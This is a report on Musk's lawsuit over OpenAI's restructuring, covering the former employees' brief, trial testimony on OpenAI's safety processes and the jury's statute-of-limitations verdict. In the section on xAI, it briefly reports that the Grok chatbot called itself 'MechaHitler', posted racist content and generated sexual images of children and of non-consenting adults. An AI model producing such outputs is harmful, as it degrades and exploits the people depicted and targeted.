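On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed a request for twelve former OpenAI employees to submit an amicus brief, which offers a court information or argument from people who are not parties to the case. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy, as Goldman (2025) noted in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. They were Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, Saunders, Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Musk had already used Kokotajlo’s and Wainwright’s words in his complaint. Saunders had answered "no comment" when he left in 2024. Leike and Sutskever did not sign.

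Their argument was about who would control OpenAI. The company planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. That corporation would run everything, and the non-profit would keep only shares in it. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with another safety-focused AGI project in some circumstances and help it instead. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the twelve former employees argued that a company controlled by shareholders could not credibly promise this, because the shareholders would want it to race ahead, perhaps "cutting corners on safety to do so". They added that OpenAI had used the non-profit's control to recruit people worried about safety, some of whom had turned down Google or Anthropic.

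This links safety to Musk's case better than his own list of departures does, because it depends on the incentives the new structure would create.

Markov also submitted a three-page declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about the non-disparagement agreements. Altman had denied knowing about their terms, but documents with his signature later came to light. Markov inferred that Altman was probably lying about other things too, and concluded that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. His declaration is more relevant to intent than the resignations are, but he was inferring from one episode, and it concerned what OpenAI told its employees, not what Altman told Musk in 2015.

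By then Markov worked at Anthropic, so he may have had an interest in OpenAI's difficulties. But he had a stronger interest in Musk losing. He told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) described the twelve as backing the suit. Markov rejected that description on X, writing, "This has nothing to do with Elon Musk". He said they wanted the non-profit to keep control because that was in the public interest. Musk was also trying to stop the restructuring, but people can want a court to preserve the non-profit's control without accepting that Altman defrauded Musk or that xAI deserves protection from a competitor.

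In a footnote to her order of 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues in the motions before her. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), in a post by a lawyer who had been local counsel on the brief, explained that a court at that stage asks only whether the plaintiff has plausibly alleged something that the law forbids. She was not yet weighing facts, so her refusal was not a judgment on whether the former employees were right.

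Leike separately criticised the restructuring as "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI" and wrote that the non-profit needed to uphold the mission. This goes beyond his resignation thread, which was about priorities and did not discuss who should control the company. It brings him closer to one of Musk's aims, but the comment did not address Musk's legal claims.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI answered the first suit mostly by attacking Musk's motives. In a March 2024 blog post, it said he was lashing out after failing to make OpenAI part of Tesla, Metz and Ghaffary reported, and it released emails in which he had supported a for-profit structure. Its lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in a court filing, according to Fortune (2024). When he sued again in August, a spokesperson replied that his earlier emails "continue to speak for themselves". If Musk himself had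 favoured a for-profit structure, it is harder to believe he gave money only because Altman promised OpenAI would never adopt one. The emails don't address Leike's criticism, since he had no part in those negotiations.

OpenAI moved to dismiss the federal suit that October, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim*. In February 2025 it rejected Musk's unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the non-profit's assets, and in April it countersued, accusing him of using "bad-faith tactics" to slow it down and gain control of AI technology. It responded to the former employees' brief by saying "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and pointing out that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, like xAI and like Anthropic, where some of the signatories now worked. The twelve signatories had objected to the non-profit giving up control it already had, and OpenAI's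 statement did not promise that the non-profit would keep it. The comparison with xAI and Anthropic is a fair reply to a different objection, that a public benefit corporation cannot be trusted with AI.

On 17 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling that would have ended the case without a trial. It had begun to call Musk "a frustrated commercial competitor", New India Abroad reported, and it argued that he had too little evidence and had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026, though she described the evidence as unclear. OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

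The case was decided on whether Musk had sued too late. OpenAI first raised this defense against the fraud claim, which had a three-year limit, saying that Altman had told Musk about a for-profit entity in 2019. Musk replied that the defendants had hidden their scheme from him. He could hardly claim that the resignations had first alerted him to a betrayal, because he had sued over one before they happened. Gonzalez Rogers declined to decide the question in May 2025. A year later, the jury found that Musk had waited too long, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

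## What the 2026 trial heard about safety, and what the jury decided

The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Musk's lawyers had to persuade a nine-member jury that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had misused money given to a charity. Safety was relevant only indirectly. OpenAI's mission was to build AGI for everyone's benefit, so evidence that it had put products ahead of safety might suggest that it had abandoned the mission. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed some such evidence but excluded the wider debate about how dangerous AI is.

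### The limits on safety evidence

Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to raise the possibility of AI wiping out humanity, but Gonzalez Rogers stopped him. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. She accepted that there were risks and thought a federal court might one day hold such a trial, but the claims before her concerned a charitable trust. According to TechRadar, she also called it ironic that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks.

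The judge was no more patient on 12 May, when Altman testified. Musk's team asked that morning to raise questions about AI safety, and she warned them that they did not want to be held in contempt, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Witnesses had still touched on some of the subject, including disruption to jobs and superhuman AI, Ortutay and O'Brien noted in *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

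The restriction made legal sense, since the chance of human extinction has no bearing on whether Altman misused donations. But it meant the jury heard about lapses in OpenAI's safety procedures without much explanation of why people like Leike thought those procedures mattered so much.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

The most direct evidence about safety came on Thursday 7 May from Rosie Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness. She had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. She was also one of the twelve former employees who later tried to submit a brief in the case. She testified that the company was "very research-focused" when she arrived and that people often talked about AGI and safety. She said that over time it "became more like a product-focused organization", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

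Campbell worked on the AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team was particularly concerned that a few companies might come to control most of the world's AI capability. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that she had also worried about OpenAI's board after Altman's return in November 2023, because the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

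In late 2024 OpenAI told her that it was dissolving her team. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her concentrate on the work she wanted to do, so she left. She told the jury it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission "without that kind of work being done". (In The Mendocino Voice's account, she learned at the same time that the Superalignment team would close too. OpenAI had in fact dissolved that team in May, so the reporter may have run two closures together.)

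Her departure supports Musk's argument better than most of those he listed in his complaint. She testified that she left because OpenAI had stopped doing safety work she thought the mission required. This is still only one person's experience, and leaving because a job has disappeared is a little different from resigning in protest.

Campbell also described a lapse in which Microsoft released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India, through its search engine Bing, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. She did not think the model presented a huge risk, but the precedent bothered her. She thought the company needed "good safety processes" that it knew people were following reliably, and would need them more as the technology became more powerful.

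Her own account makes the release in India poor evidence that OpenAI put dangerous products on the market. It better supports Leike's complaint, made without examples, that safety processes had come second to products for years. The release took place before November 2023, and TechCrunch described it as one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman. But one missed review, in a release by a partner company, can't show how OpenAI usually behaved.

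OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined Campbell about money and computing power. She accepted that building AGI probably required a lot of funding, but said that building a superintelligent system without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined. According to The Mendocino Voice, she also said that commercial products needed large amounts of computing power, but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The two answers are compatible if she took the mission to be benefiting humanity rather than building AGI.

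### The former director and the expert on charities

The same day, the jury watched parts of a video deposition by Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and resigned after Altman's return. She said the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight. TechCrunch reported that these concerns included his failure to tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT and a lie to another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Helen Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policy.

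McCauley's main point was about the non-profit board's duty to oversee the for-profit business. The board relied on the chief executive for much of what it knew, and she said the directors could not trust that information, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". This fits Toner's statement that the board fired Altman over trust, but it also matters for safety, because a board can't enforce a safety rule if it doesn't know when someone has broken it. McCauley had left six months before Leike resigned, so she did not see the board's work from the inside during the period he complained about most. She argued that one chief executive should not be making such decisions alone and that advanced AI needed stronger regulation.

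David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, then testified as Musk's paid expert on how charities should be run. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His reasoning was close to Campbell's, but his opinion depended on facts that Molo still had to prove.

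Randall Jackson, for OpenAI, pointed out that the non-profit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not pursue for lack of money, and Schizer answered that a more careful board could have got it more money. Jackson's question was a good response to the charge that insiders had stripped the charity of its wealth, but a much weaker response to the complaint about safety, because the Superalignment team's problem was how OpenAI divided its resources.

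### Sutskever and Altman, and the missing Leike

Sutskever testified for about an hour on 11 May. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he said the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". That makes the team's shortage of compute look worse, but WIRED doesn't report him linking his own departure to how OpenAI treated the team.

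Sutskever was much more direct about Altman. He had considered acting to remove Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about a year gathering evidence of dishonesty for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He explained that executives cannot reach "any grand goal" without correct information. He also criticised his fellow directors for rushing the firing.

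Other parts of his testimony helped OpenAI. He supported its position that Musk had never negotiated special promises in return for his donations, and he said the consensus had been to raise money by becoming a for-profit. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he told the judge. He disclosed that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, so his defence of the for-profit should be treated with some caution.

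Altman took the stand the next day. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he found it hard to "wrap [his] head around" the accusation that he had tried to steal a charity, and that he argued a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. He also testified that after ChatGPT came out "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", both for research and for the models the public was using. The Superalignment team had done badly in this competition for computing power. Molo spent much of his cross-examination on whether Altman was honest, listing people who had called Altman a liar until the judge told Molo to move on.

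Coverage of the trial hardly mentioned Leike, and TechCrunch, WIRED and The Mendocino Voice left him out of their accounts of the safety testimony. It is unclear whether the jury saw his resignation thread, because lawyers can put a document into evidence without reporters noticing. Musk had quoted the thread in his complaint, but it does not seem to have been a prominent part of his case at trial. The rule against hearsay may be one reason, since it generally stops a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that its contents are true. Campbell could give similar evidence in person and answer questions about it.

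### Musk's own record and xAI

Musk was the trial's first witness, and OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, used the cross-examination to attack Musk's image as a defender of safety. Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had claimed that his meeting with President Obama was about AI safety, Axios reported. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026), Savitt also confronted Musk about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses" and got him to admit that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. An OpenAI employee later testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

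Musk's lawyers tried to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial and partly succeeded. Lopatto (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers allowed a limited line of questions because Musk had testified about the different motives of for-profit and non-profit organisations, but excluded safety details of any specific product. Savitt approached the subject indirectly, asking Musk whether racist or sexist training material could have a bad effect on an AI system and bringing up a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that xAI was fighting, according to The Verge's *Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender*.

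The headline refers to a 2025 episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Axios also noted that the chatbot had published racist posts and made sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. In January 2026 xAI restricted image generation to paying users after people had used Grok to make sexually explicit deepfakes, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework, but it declined to tell TechCrunch about its current approach to aligning AGI.

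OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The comparison was speculative because her inside knowledge was of OpenAI, but Grok's public record gives it some support. It makes Musk a less credible critic and makes it harder to believe that concern for safety was his main reason for suing. It doesn't refute his claim about OpenAI's priorities, since OpenAI could be considerably safer than xAI and still put its products ahead of alignment research.

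### The verdict

On Monday 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have decided differently, but she adopted it at once. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim, which Fortune (2026) gave as three years in this case. Musk filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024, so the three-year period went back to August 2021. The judge might have decided the question herself if the facts had been clear, but the two sides disagreed about when Musk should have known what OpenAI was doing. Musk said he did not think his trust had been violated until the board fired Altman in November 2023. OpenAI argued that the claims were much older, because his direct donations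 had stopped in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit in 2019, as Schrager reported in the Daily Journal.

The evidence about what Musk should have known was bad for him. Altman testified that he had discussed the for-profit with Musk in detail and emailed him the term sheet, a summary of the proposed investment. Musk's reply that he had not read it was weak. The effort to show that OpenAI later neglected safety could not make up for this, because Campbell's team closed in 2024 and the jury was asking what Musk could have discovered years earlier.

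The jury found OpenAI and its founders "not liable" only because Musk's claims were late, so it decided nothing about OpenAI's safety. Jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that they did not reach the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its employees for a rival business.

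Musk called this a "calendar technicality". Savitt told reporters, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one," according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Savitt had a point, since the jury had to decide a factual dispute about what Musk knew and did not accept his account. But Savitt also said the verdict meant that Musk had held back his claims to use as a competitor's weapon, and the jury made no finding about that. Musk overreached too when he wrote that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

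A verdict on the merits might not have settled the safety question either. In an interview included in The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026), Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial, said she thought Musk would have lost even if he had sued in time. A charitable trust needs a specific purpose, and no witness remembered Musk attaching conditions to his donations. Even Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and the mother of several of his children, could not recall any. The jury could have rejected his case for that reason without considering whether Campbell was right about OpenAI.

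### After the verdict

While the jury deliberated, the judge began hearing evidence about what Musk should receive if he won. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had testified for an hour and attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk announced a verdict. Musk had also asked for Altman's removal and for continuing court supervision of OpenAI's mission to develop AGI safely, which was the remedy most relevant to the researchers' concerns. The verdict went against him, so he won neither the money nor the supervision.

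Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that on 26 May Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal, and were also preparing for a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. An appeal would first have to address the time limit, because he lost on that ground. If he succeeded, further proceedings on the charitable trust would probably follow, and Gonzalez Rogers had already said that she would not let them become a trial about the dangers of AI.
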